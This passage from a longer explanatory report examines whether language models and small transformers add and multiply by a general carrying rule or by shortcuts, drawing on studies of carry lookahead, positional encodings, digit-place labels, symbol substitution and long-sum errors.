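| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
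| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 5 = 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method gives 900 instead of 1000. It carries from the units to the tens but misses the carry's effect on the hundreds and thousands digits. If it chose at random whether a carry reached each of those two digits, it would produce 0, 900, 1000 or 1900, each a quarter of the time.

Yet this method gets 91 percent of random three-digit sums right, if all digits are equally likely and leading zeros are allowed. It fails only if a column that generates a carry has a column summing to 9 immediately to its left. The units column generates a carry in 45 percent of sums, and the tens column sums to 9 in 10 percent, so the chance of both is 0.45 × 0.1 = 4.5 percent. The chance is the same that the tens column generates a carry and the hundreds column sums to 9. These two failures can't occur in the same sum,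 because the tens column would have to sum to both 9 and at least 10, so the total failure rate is exactly 9 percent.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, which is this report's own calculation and does not come from Baeumel and colleagues. Suppose that a method looks k columns to the right and assumes that no carry comes from beyond them. It fails if a column generates a carry and the next k columns to its left all sum to 9, which has a probability of 0.1^k × 0.45 at any given place. In a sum of two d-digit numbers, there are d − k places where such a run can start. The share of wrong sums is therefore

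(d − k) × 0.1^k × 0.45.

The formula is exact if d is at most 2k + 1. With longer numbers, two failures can occur in the same sum, and the formula counts that sum twice, so its result is too high. For twenty-digit numbers and a one-column lookahead, it gives 85.5 percent, while the true share is 60 percent. The table shows the exact shares.

| Digits in each number | Wrong with one-column lookahead | Two columns | Three columns |
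|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 percent | 0.45 percent | 0 |
| 5 | 17 percent | 1.35 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 3.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 20 | 60 percent | 7.9 percent | 0.8 percent |

Each extra column that the associations cover cuts the errors to about a tenth or less. A system can therefore improve from mediocre to excellent on random sums by learning slightly longer associations, without learning the loop that carries a 1 across any number of columns.

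In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, and found that it behaved much like the two-column version. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, it combined information from that column and the two to its right. It could do 45 + 55 = 100, but was unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two columns. A pure two-column method would answer 0, because it would carry into the hundreds, turning the 9 there into a 0, but miss the carry into the thousands. That method would still get more than 98 percent of random five-digit sums right.

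Transformers are not always limited to a short lookahead. The small, accurate networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) resolved carries across several columns in numbers of 5 to 13 digits. When the researchers changed only the carry that decided a chain of carries, the answer digits that depended on it changed and the others did not. Larger language models can still make the kind of mistake a faulty carry would cause. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers at a time, and most of its wrong digits at one position were off by exactly 1.

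### First and last digits of products

Multiplication also gives evidence of shortcuts, because the digit that is easiest for a person is not always easiest for a model. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic*, studied Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, language models released in 2023. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, two versions of Llama 2 confidently predicted that the first digit was 2. But they gave the correct last digit in only about 20 percent of samples, though finding it requires only 2 × 2 = 4.

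Averaged over ten products of two five-digit numbers, the larger Llama 2 model assigned a probability of 86 percent to the correct first digit and only 13 percent to the correct last digit. For Mistral, the figures were 99 and 22 percent. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits of the answer, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 43 percent for Llama 2 and 55 percent for Mistral, even though you can work out the last digit without them.

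Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably round the numbers internally. Since 600 × 400 is 240,000, rounding gives the right first digit for 592 × 392. Rounding can't always work, because sometimes the first digit depends on the entire calculation. For example, the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with 9, but the square of the next whole number begins with 1.

The study does not establish the mechanism, because the researchers inferred the rounding from the models' answers. The poor results on last digits may also have more than one cause. In the 592 × 392 example, Llama 2's most likely continuation at the sixth position was the end of the answer instead of a digit, so the model may have failed to track how long the answer should be.

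Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, got a different result for last digits. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B specifically on products of numbers with three to five digits. The models soon got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95 percent of the time, while accuracy in the middle fell to about 10 percent, the level of guessing. Correlations can explain why the last digit of a product is easier to learn than that of a sum. If one number ends in 0, so does the product, and if it ends in 5, the product ends in 0 or 5. The last digit of one input gives about 0.68 bits of information about the last digit of a product, but none about the last digit of a sum.

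Deng and colleagues explain the pattern with "subgroups", small sets of input digits used to predict one digit of the answer. To measure a subgroup's quality, they set all the other input digits to 0, do the calculation and count how often that answer digit is still right. The last digits of the two factors predict the last digit of the product with a quality of 100 percent. The first digits of the factors predict the first digit of the product fairly well. A middle digit depends on many partial products and carries, so no small subgroup predicts it well. They conclude that the model learns small, reliable subgroups first and larger ones only where errors remain.

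The same measure applies to the lookahead in addition, because setting the ignored digits to 0 amounts to assuming that they produce no carry. For the hundreds digit of a random three-digit sum, the two hundreds digits alone have a quality of 50.5 percent. Adding the two tens digits raises it by 45 points to 95.5 percent, and adding the units digits raises it by only another 4.5 points, to 100 percent. A model therefore gains less from learning longer associations, which are also harder to find.

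The evidence from Deng and colleagues is a match between two curves, one for the quality of small subgroups and one for accuracy. This match does not show that their models used subgroups in place of a procedure. A learner acquiring long multiplication step by step would also find the middle digits hardest, because they take the most work.

Later experiments show that a network can start with the easy digits and still learn the hard ones. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), networks given ordinary training learned the digits at the ends but never those in the middle, and a larger network did no better. With an extra training signal, networks learned the middle digits too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) got the same result for products of two four-digit numbers by putting spaces between the digits, without which the networks never learned the middle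 ones. Even with the spaces, the networks learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last.

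## Why does a model that has seen every two-digit sum fail on three-digit sums?

A model can see every two-digit sum and still fail on three-digit ones because two-digit sums don't require it to learn how columns work in general. Those sums contain all 200 local facts, but a network can fit the sums with links that hold only at particular places in the text. Shintani found several such faults in a very small network and repaired them one at a time, which showed in some detail what was missing.

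The network was a single-layer transformer. All its training sums had the same layout, with zeros filling the empty places, as in 49+07=056. Shintani scored it by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right, and averaged the results over five training runs with different random starting points.

### One extra zero

Shintani added one more leading zero to every number in the two-digit sums, as in 049+007=0056. The values and the carries stayed the same, but accuracy fell from 92.0 percent to 0.08 percent.

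The extra zeros move almost every character. Suppose a network has learned to write the ninth character by adding the second and the fifth. In 49+07=056 those characters are 9 and 7, so the network correctly writes 6 as the units digit. In 049+007=0056 the ninth character is the thousands digit, and the second and fifth characters are 4 and 0, which come from different columns.

To fix this, Shintani added the same 10,000 sums, written in the longer layout, to the training data. Accuracy rose to 44.3 percent in that layout but fell to 58.9 percent in the original one. The network still got no genuine three-digit sums right, even when no carry entered the hundreds column. Shintani also tried three other ways of marking positions, including one in which digits of the same place value share a label, and a version with no marking at all. Without examples in the longer layout, none of these got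 more than 0.06 percent of the longer sums right.

### A hundreds digit that only signals a carry

In a sum of two two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. A network can therefore set that digit from the carry alone. This rule agrees with addition on all 10,000 training sums, as quus agrees with plus on small numbers, but it gives 0 for the hundreds digit of 241 + 320, which should be 5.

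Shintani found signs of this rule in a network trained on both layouts. Before writing a digit, the network gives each candidate a score, and the digit that would signal a carry or its absence scored far above the correct one. After extra training on examples aimed at this error, the correct digit scored higher. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network then got the first two digits of the four-digit answer right 69 percent of the time. A control network, given the same amount of extra training on sums it had already learned, got them right 0.1 percent of the time.

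The repaired network still got 3.3 percent of these sums completely right. When the first two digits of its answer were correct, the last two were both correct only 5 percent of the time.

### Wrong digits at the end

The next comparison used copies of a network whose carry fault Shintani had already repaired. Each copy received the same amount of additional data. On sums with a carry into the hundreds, the control copy scored 41.6 percent. Examples that taught only the upper digits made no difference (41.4 percent), and examples that taught only the lower digits helped somewhat (51.2 percent). Examples that taught the lower digits together with their matching upper digits helped most (70.0 percent). The network had apparently learned many of the pieces but not which ones went together.

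A larger network with two layers produced results in the same order. When it got the first two digits right but the answer wrong, only the tens digit was wrong in 95 to 97 percent of cases. This digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. In a final experiment with ten training runs, examples aimed at this pattern raised accuracy on the hardest sums (1,000 or more) from 66.4 to 82.2 percent.

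The table compares each targeted repair with its control on these hardest sums.

| Fault | Equal amount of other data | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit signals a carry | 1.2 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Wrong lower digits, one-layer network | 39.0 percent | 58.5 percent |
| Wrong lower digits, two-layer network | 45.8 percent | 71.6 percent |
| Tens digit too low or too high | 66.4 percent | 82.2 percent |

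The controls show that the content of the extra examples mattered, because the same amount of practice on other examples helped much less. The comparisons started from different networks, so the rows don't show one network's steady progress. The first repair, the longer layout, had no such control. Shintani instead compared it with other ways of marking positions.

The final score also doesn't show that the network extended what it knew about two-digit sums. From the second fault onward, the repairs had to supply what those sums leave out, such as hundreds digits above 1. Even then, the network got almost one in five of the hardest sums wrong. A larger network might have different faults, but the central problem would remain, because two-digit sums don't determine the role of a third column.

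### Why a new place is unlike an old one

"Length generalization" means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Transformers often lack it because of how they represent the order of tokens. A transformer takes in many tokens at once, so it needs a way to distinguish 12 from 21. One common method is an absolute position embedding, a list of learned numbers for each place in the text, which the network adds to the numbers that represent the token there.

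Training adjusts the list for a position only when a token appears there. If every training sum is nine characters long, the lists for the tenth, eleventh and twelfth positions keep their random starting values. Positions that the model has seen in training can also cause errors. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, point out that in sums of two three-digit numbers, the leading digits are always in positions 1 and 5, so the simplest solution is to pair those positions. In a sum of four-digit numbers, position 4 holds a digit instead of the plus sign, and the training data doesn't determine what the model should do with a digit there.

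A person adding by columns follows an instruction such as "move one column to the left", which works for the third column as well as the second. A network with absolute positions can fit its training data with a separate set of links for each column. In He and Wu's terms, such a network uses a coordinate, which takes a new value when the input gets longer.

### Place markers, reversed answers and written steps

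One early remedy was to write each digit's place value next to it. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) wrote 832 as "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". They trained versions of T5, a language model already trained on ordinary text, on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them mostly on 60-digit numbers. The version with 220 million weights got 86.2 percent of the sums right, the one with 770 million got 44.2 percent, and the one with 3 billion got 98.8 percent. All three scored zero when trained on up to 15 digits and tested on 20.

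In one 61-digit answer, a model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits wrote the correct markers from 10e60 down to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27 and continued to the end, leaving out ten digits. More training data didn't help. With 100,000, one million or 10 million training examples of up to 30 digits, the 770-million-weight model got between 20 and 50 percent right on 60-digit numbers. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a theoretical result consistent with this, that making training examples longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

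In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) instead made each step easier by reversing the answers, so that the network writes the units first. Their transformer of 10.6 million weights learned three-digit addition almost perfectly from a few thousand such sums, but never reached 100 percent accuracy with answers in the ordinary order. When the training examples also spelled out the intermediate steps in detail, 1,000 examples were enough. Lee and colleagues also kept 500 numbers out of training, and with reversed answers the network got every test sum containing them right.

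The model cannot handle numbers of unfamiliar length. A network trained on sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers, with the digits of each sum reversed, failed on four-digit numbers and even on two-digit ones. Another, trained on numbers of one to seven digits with the sums in ordinary order, failed on eight-digit numbers.

The written steps show how this can happen. A network trained on numbers of up to three digits was given 8,465 + 3,541. It listed the digits of the first number as 8, 4, 6 and those of the second as 3, 5, 1. It then added 846 and 351 correctly, so it answered 1,197 instead of 12,006. When the researchers supplied the complete lists of digits, the network dropped the last digit of each number in the next step and added 846 and 354. Lee and colleagues conclude that their models learned a "mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths". In this example, though,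 the network carried correctly but failed to include all four digits of each number in the addition.

Reversing the answer does not identify which digits belong together. When Nogueira and colleagues reversed it, their 220-million-weight model's accuracy on the longer numbers fell from 86.2 percent to zero. Shen and colleagues saw networks leave out digits when writing their steps. They put random spaces between the characters, so digits no longer had fixed positions, and in another format repeated more of the problem at every step. With such changes, networks trained on 10 digits could add 12-digit numbers.

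### Labels for digit places

Another approach puts a letter in front of each digit to show its place value. With the units first, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. Depending on the random starting point, this method can produce a network that is almost perfect on 100-digit sums or one that gets every 90-digit sum wrong.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, moved these labels from the text into the network. Their "Abacus Embeddings" label each digit by its position, counting from the start of the number. With the units written first, the units digits of both inputs and the answer share one label, the tens digits share the next, and so on. During training the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100, so a network that sees only 20-digit numbers still learns labels up to about 120.

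McLeish and colleagues trained transformers on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer was 92.9 percent accurate, and a looped one, which applies the same layers repeatedly, was 99.1 percent accurate. The networks could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the maximum length in training. This suggests that lining up the digits was a large part of the difficulty.

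The shared labels in Shintani's experiment did not have this effect, probably because the training sums were all the same length. The hundreds label appeared only in answers, and only with a 0 or a 1.

### Longer sums in 2025 and 2026

Transformers trained on addition still have trouble with numbers much longer than those in their training data. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, report that the best methods extend to two to seven times the training length, with accuracy falling as the numbers get longer. One of these methods reached 500 digits after training on up to 160. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise reports that large extensions are still hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning of positions and training.

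Barman and colleagues tested six remedies, three of them on addition. The first, a "column-state decoder", gave the model each number's digits sorted into columns and had a separate component write the answer, starting with the units digit. The second added numerical features to the ordinary text and trained the model to keep track of carries and digit places. The third used labels like those of McLeish and colleagues. The table shows the results for two small language models.

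| Model and remedy | Longest training numbers | Within training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, none | 6 digits | 30.2 percent | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small, column-state decoder | 6 digits | 99.5 percent | 58.3 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 20 digits | 76.1 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, numerical features | 20 digits | 98.5 percent | 73.4 percent | 10.4 percent |
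| Qwen3-0.6B, digit-place labels | 20 digits | 91.8 percent | 72.9 percent | 34.2 percent |

The other three remedies addressed a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. Barman and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, trained networks to write a running verdict after each number, and changed the formula that sets how strongly a network weighs earlier tokens. Stating the rule helped on short and medium sequences, and the running verdicts helped on longer ones, but accuracy still eventually collapsed as the sequences grew.

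Barman and colleagues conclude that added structure extends the range over which a rule works but doesn't determine how the rule should continue beyond it. Such structure can achieve more than their figures show. They report 34 percent accuracy at 23 or 24 digits, while McLeish and colleagues report 99 percent at up to 100 digits. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference, since Barman and colleagues used 50,000 sums in a typical run and McLeish and colleagues used 20 million.

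Papazov and colleagues got much further by giving a small network a grid to work on, like squared paper. At each step the network reads one square, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring square. They trained it on 250 worked examples of decimal addition with numbers of at most three digits. The examples showed every symbol read and written and every move, but not the internal states of the program that produced them. The trained network then passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest length they tried. One test added two numbers made entirely of nines, which took more than 50 million steps.

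This network reads only the current symbol and its own internal state, so it encounters nothing new at column 5,000. Papazov and colleagues extracted a finite table of rules from the trained network and proved that these rules add numbers of any length. The proof also applies to the network if its internal states match the table on every input, but they could check this only on samples.

The short examples alone did not guarantee this result. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty controller for binary addition that matches every worked example of up to three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. It needs 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct program. Several of their larger networks were big enough to hold the faulty version, yet most of these passed every test up to 5,000 digits. The researchers don't yet know what in the training favoured a rule that kept working.

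### Does marking the places give away the rule?

A sceptic can object that a network with built-in place labels hasn't learned addition from examples, because its designers gave it part of the rule. The labels line up the digits, which is the first step in column addition. Barman and colleagues note that the network still has to learn how to carry, because the labels contain no procedure for it. But they also think the bias the labels introduce accounts for most of the network's success.

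One reply to this objection is that people get the same help. As McLeish and colleagues observe, people also begin long addition by lining up the digits, and children learn to do this from teachers, not from a list of finished sums. If such help disqualified a network, it would disqualify nearly everyone who can add. Whether a system has the rule depends on what it does, and the IBM 1620 had the rule even though engineers built it in. The objection does count against the claim that a network discovered addition from sums alone.

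The comparison with children is limited, however, because Abacus Embeddings only mark which digits belong together. A child who understands place value knows that each place is worth ten times the one to its right, and can apply this to a place she has never used. Each Abacus label is a separate list of learned numbers, so a network trained only up to label 120 has no basis for treating label 121 as the next one or using it the same way.

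The network on squared paper needs no such labels because moving one square to the left is the same action everywhere. But its training examples showed every step of the procedure, which is more help than the labels provide.

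## Do today's large language models add by a rule?

Large language models working without a calculator do not add with the accuracy of a system that follows the rule flawlessly, but tests of their answers do not show whether they lack the rule or have it and often make errors in applying it. They are less accurate when the digits are replaced with new symbols, when the two numbers are swapped and when the numbers are longer. A system that applied the rule unreliably would have some of the same problems.

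The evidence comes mainly from three studies published in 2025 and 2026. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores do not cover the newest ones.

### Swapping the two numbers

For someone who adds by columns, 38 + 47 is no harder than 47 + 38. Yan and colleagues tested whether this is also true of language models. They built 100,000 sums from numbers of up to twenty digits, with every sum appearing in both orders. They then asked seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families (2024) to solve each sum ten times.

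Their most striking figure is that models with 7 or 8 billion weights got the sum right in one order and wrong in the other in about 20 percent of the 50,000 pairs. But random mistakes alone would produce many such pairs, even from someone who knows how to add. If a model's accuracy is a and its mistakes fall at random, it will be right in the first order and wrong in the second with probability a(1 − a). Qwen2.5-7B got 83 percent of the sums right, so the expected share is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 14 percent. The actual count was 7,442 pairs, or 15 percent.

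A stricter count gives better evidence because it includes only pairs that a model got right on all ten attempts in one order and wrong on all ten in the other, with some randomness in how it chose its words. There were 1,771 such pairs (3.5 percent) for Llama 3.3 70B, 151 for Qwen2.5-7B and 25 for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Random slips would almost never produce this pattern, so these errors must depend on the order of the numbers. Even so, a person using the column method could make the same kind of error, for example if she remembered 7 + 8 correctly but misremembered 8 + 7.

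### Letters in place of digits

Yan and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with letters. In one version, 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt supplied every fact and step needed to do the addition: the 55 single-letter sums and instructions for lining up the columns and carrying. It also included two worked examples.

| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
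| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 percent | 7.5 percent |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 percent | 9.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 percent | 16.1 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 percent | 4.0 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.1 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 91.1 percent | 10.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 99.2 percent | 56.0 percent |

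Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns of familiar digits and have not learned an abstract rule. The scores show that skill with digits carries over poorly to letters. But the test also requires a model to learn a new code on the spot and use it without error for up to twenty columns. Most adults would also make mistakes on dcce + dae, even though they can add. The models' tokenizers may make the task harder by splitting a string like dcce into pieces that don't match the columns.

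Exact-match scoring penalizes long sums heavily. A system that handled each column correctly 90 percent of the time would get only 0.9^20, or 12 percent, of twenty-column sums completely right. One set of results for Qwen2.5-7B is close to what a constant success rate per column would produce. The model got 55.4 percent of the letter sums right with one to three columns, 24.3 percent with four to six, 9.4 percent with seven to nine and 3.7 percent with ten to twelve. A constant 75 percent chance of success per column would give 56, 24, 10 and 4 percent at the middle of each range. But in another comparison, the same model's score fell from 29 percent on the shortest sums to 0.07 percent on the next group, which is much too steep a drop for a constant error rate.

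Models trained to reason by writing out long intermediate work before answering often lost much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 43 percentage points, compared with 92 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The distilled Llama model in the table, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, did somewhat worse than Llama 3.3 70B with digits but almost seven times as well with letters. Such training doesn't always help, and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gained hardly anything. Still, if more careful working can get half of the letter sums right, a low score on this test doesn't prove that a model has no general procedure.

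Further training provides a stronger argument for pattern matching. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary digit sums, its accuracy rose from 83.0 to 97.2 percent on those sums but fell from 0.6 percent to zero on sums written with letters. Training it on letter sums instead raised its accuracy on them to 30.7 percent but reduced its accuracy on digit sums to zero. If the model had been using one rule for both notations, training in either should have improved its accuracy in the other, or at least not reduced it. Part of the drop to zero may come from the model answering in the wrong notation, but that would not explain why training on digit sums didn't improve its accuracy on letter sums.

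In a variant, digits stood for other digits. For example, 0 and 1 were swapped. Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.3 percent of the shortest sums right, compared with 55.4 percent when the symbols were letters. The links it had already learned between digits probably interfered with the new code.

### Misaligned numbers

In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary digits and made the numbers longer. They drew 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model to write just the answer. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, all from 2024 or 2025. All became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

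Most of the wrong answers came from lining the numbers up wrongly or getting a borderline carry wrong. These two mistakes account for 87.9 percent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the other three models, the share ranges from 55.6 to 77.5 percent. Claude's errors were mostly carry errors, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments.

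The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If a model shifts the first number one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum like this one, which a random answer would do only about 0.002 percent of the time. With a shift of one place, five of those six digits come from adding two numbers, so a model that makes this mistake has still added several misaligned columns correctly. The error is evidence that the model has trouble lining up the digits, but not that it has trouble adding and carrying.

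Part of the cause is how the models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left and puts any leftover digits at the end, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o also read three digits at a time, and their most common shift was three places. The Gemini and Gemma models read single digits and usually shifted by one. But long tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often.

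These findings weaken another of Yan and colleagues' tests. They argued that a system using one rule should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer, and found that many models did worse at four to six digits than at eight to ten. But GPT-5's results show that accuracy can rise with length because of how a model reads the digits, regardless of how it adds them. Qwen2.5-7B's results are also less erratic than this description suggests. Its accuracy fell from 99.5 percent at one digit to 89.3 percent at six, 79.3 percent at ten and 51.5 percent at nineteen, and the only sizeable rise was to 57.7 percent at twenty.

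Differences in tokens also complicate comparisons between models. In Yan and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights got 83.7 percent of the sums right and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion got 72.6 percent. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists only the Llama model as using multi-digit tokens. The models were also trained differently, so tokens may be only one reason the smaller model did better.

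### Borderline carries

A column is borderline if its total, including any carry coming in, is 9 or 10. A model may wrongly carry from a 9, which makes the next digit of the answer too large by 1. It may also fail to carry from a 10, which makes that digit too small by 1. For example, failing to carry in 11 + 19 gives an answer in the twenties instead of 30. About one column in five is borderline in a long random sum.

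Bie and colleagues propose a very simple account of these errors. A model gets each borderline carry wrong with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. For a sum with n borderline carries, the chance of a correct answer is then

(1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.01 and n is 15, the result is 0.99^15 = 0.86, so a model that handles 99 percent of borderline carries correctly still gets 14 percent of these sums wrong. If p is 0.05, a model gets more than half of them wrong.

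The formula also predicts where the first error should occur. The chance of exactly i correct borderline carries before the first wrong one is p(1 − p)^i, so the first error is most likely at the first borderline carry and less likely at each later one. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, which were typically about 75 digits long. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, then compared the predicted positions of the first error with the actual ones. The predictions matched very well for Gemma 3 27B and fairly well for the others, though several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last borderline carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

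This pattern is compatible with a rule, because a clerk who knows how to add but gets one borderline carry in a hundred wrong would produce the same curve.

The location of the errors is more informative. If a model missed carries at random in long random sums, about one in five of the missed carries would be in columns that total exactly 10. Likewise, if it added false carries at random, about one in five would be at a 9. But Bie and colleagues found that errors at 9 and 10 were far more common than any other combination. The models seem to have trouble detecting whether a total has reached 10, which is different from failing to carry.

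A shortcut that uses only the next column to predict a carry would lead to many of these errors, because it can't determine the carry when the two digits there sum to 9. A system with the full rule might also fail in the same places if it worked from left to right and didn't follow a chain of carries correctly. Neither account explains a missed carry from 4 + 6 with no incoming carry, since those two digits alone determine the result. Bie and colleagues' count combines such columns with those like 4 + 5 plus a carry. Counting them separately would show whether the models make errors on single columns or fail to use columns far enough to the right.

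### Supplying the rule

If a model hasn't learned the rule from its training, a tester can put the rule in the prompt. Barman and colleagues did this with a procedure that keeps four records: the remaining digits of each number, the carry, and the answer so far. At each step, the model should add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, put the new digit in front of the answer, and remove the digits it has used. For 95 + 17, the records go through these states:

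| Step | First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 17 | 0 | empty |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The last carry then goes in front, giving 112. The models had to write down every state before giving the sum. Barman and colleagues (2025) used 100 sums at each length and turned off the Qwen3 models' separate thinking mode.

Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of five-digit sums right and 39 percent of thirty-five-digit sums. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 percent to zero over the same range. If the chance of error per column were constant, Qwen would get 0.9^7, or 48 percent, of the longer sums right, because they have seven times as many columns. Its actual score is not much lower. The same calculation gives 25 percent for Llama, so its score of zero means that something else went wrong on long sums.

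The states Qwen wrote show that most of its correct answers at five digits did not come from correct steps. Only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of states. The paper's appendix reports no correct executions at all under a more lenient comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 24, but the conclusion holds either way. Across 1,000 sums of up to fifty digits, Qwen removed the last digits properly in more than 99.9 percent of steps. It wrote the right carry in only 49.4 percent of steps, about as often as a constant guess would be right, and the right answer digit in 14.2 percent.

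For 55,900 + 40,560, Qwen shortened the two numbers correctly but put a 0 in front of the answer at every step. Its final state would have given 100,000, but it then wrote the correct sum, 96,460. Of its 594 correct answers, only 28 matched the result of its written states.

Qwen failed to carry out the supplied procedure, so it must have found most of these sums in some other way. We can't tell from this failure whether its other method was a rule. A person who could add in her head might also fill in an unfamiliar form carelessly and then write the right answer at the bottom.

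The supplied rule still helped Qwen on long sums. At thirty-five digits it got 39 percent right with the rule, 26 percent when asked only for the answer and 14 percent when asked for a brief plan and a step-by-step calculation. This may be because copying out the shrinking numbers, a step it performed almost perfectly, made it easier to keep the digits lined up. The other models nearly always did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts.

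Yan and colleagues also found that stating the rule could lower a model's score for handling carries. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by about 29 points when they added the steps of column addition and worked examples to the prompt. Another language model, Phi-4, was used to grade the carries, so this figure is less certain than a count of correct sums. When Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to explain addition in its own words first, its score stayed about the same.

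Barman and colleagues ran a further experiment that separates knowing a rule from calculating with it. They gave models 214 word problems and asked for a general formula, such as (a − b − c) × d for the income from eggs left over after breakfast and baking. Each model then had to apply its own formula to new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It got the right result for 181 of these with ordinary numbers, but for only 90 when the numbers had up to thirteen digits. The formulas were correct in both cases, so the mistakes were in the arithmetic, which involved multiplication and division as well as addition.

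### Immediate answers

How well a model adds depends heavily on whether it must answer at once, can write intermediate steps or can use a calculator. Scores from the three main studies can't be compared directly because the studies set different conditions. Yan and colleagues asked for step-by-step work. Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text first, and the paper does not report how much the models did this. Barman and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning but asked for visible steps in two of their three prompts.

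A model that must answer immediately has to do all the work inside the network, and models can do a fair amount this way. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions without letting them write out any reasoning. The best of them, such as GPT-5.5 (2026), correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

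Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, provide figures for arithmetic. They turned off reasoning and put ten solved examples in the prompt. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and the other was to work out an expression with five to seven nested operations. These are some of the scores, published in July 2026:

| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested operations |
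|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 percent | 61.7 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 percent | 51.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 percent | 99.8 percent |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each company ran its model. But GPT-5.5's scores make it hard to argue that language models are bad at arithmetic unless they write out the steps. The scores don't show how GPT-5.5 adds, because very good shortcuts could also work on numbers this short.

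A network can also give immediate answers by an exact method. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an adding mechanism directly into the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The altered models got every test sum right from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. These networks evidently had room for a method that was reliable up to at least 30 digits, but their ordinary training had not given them one.

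### Written steps

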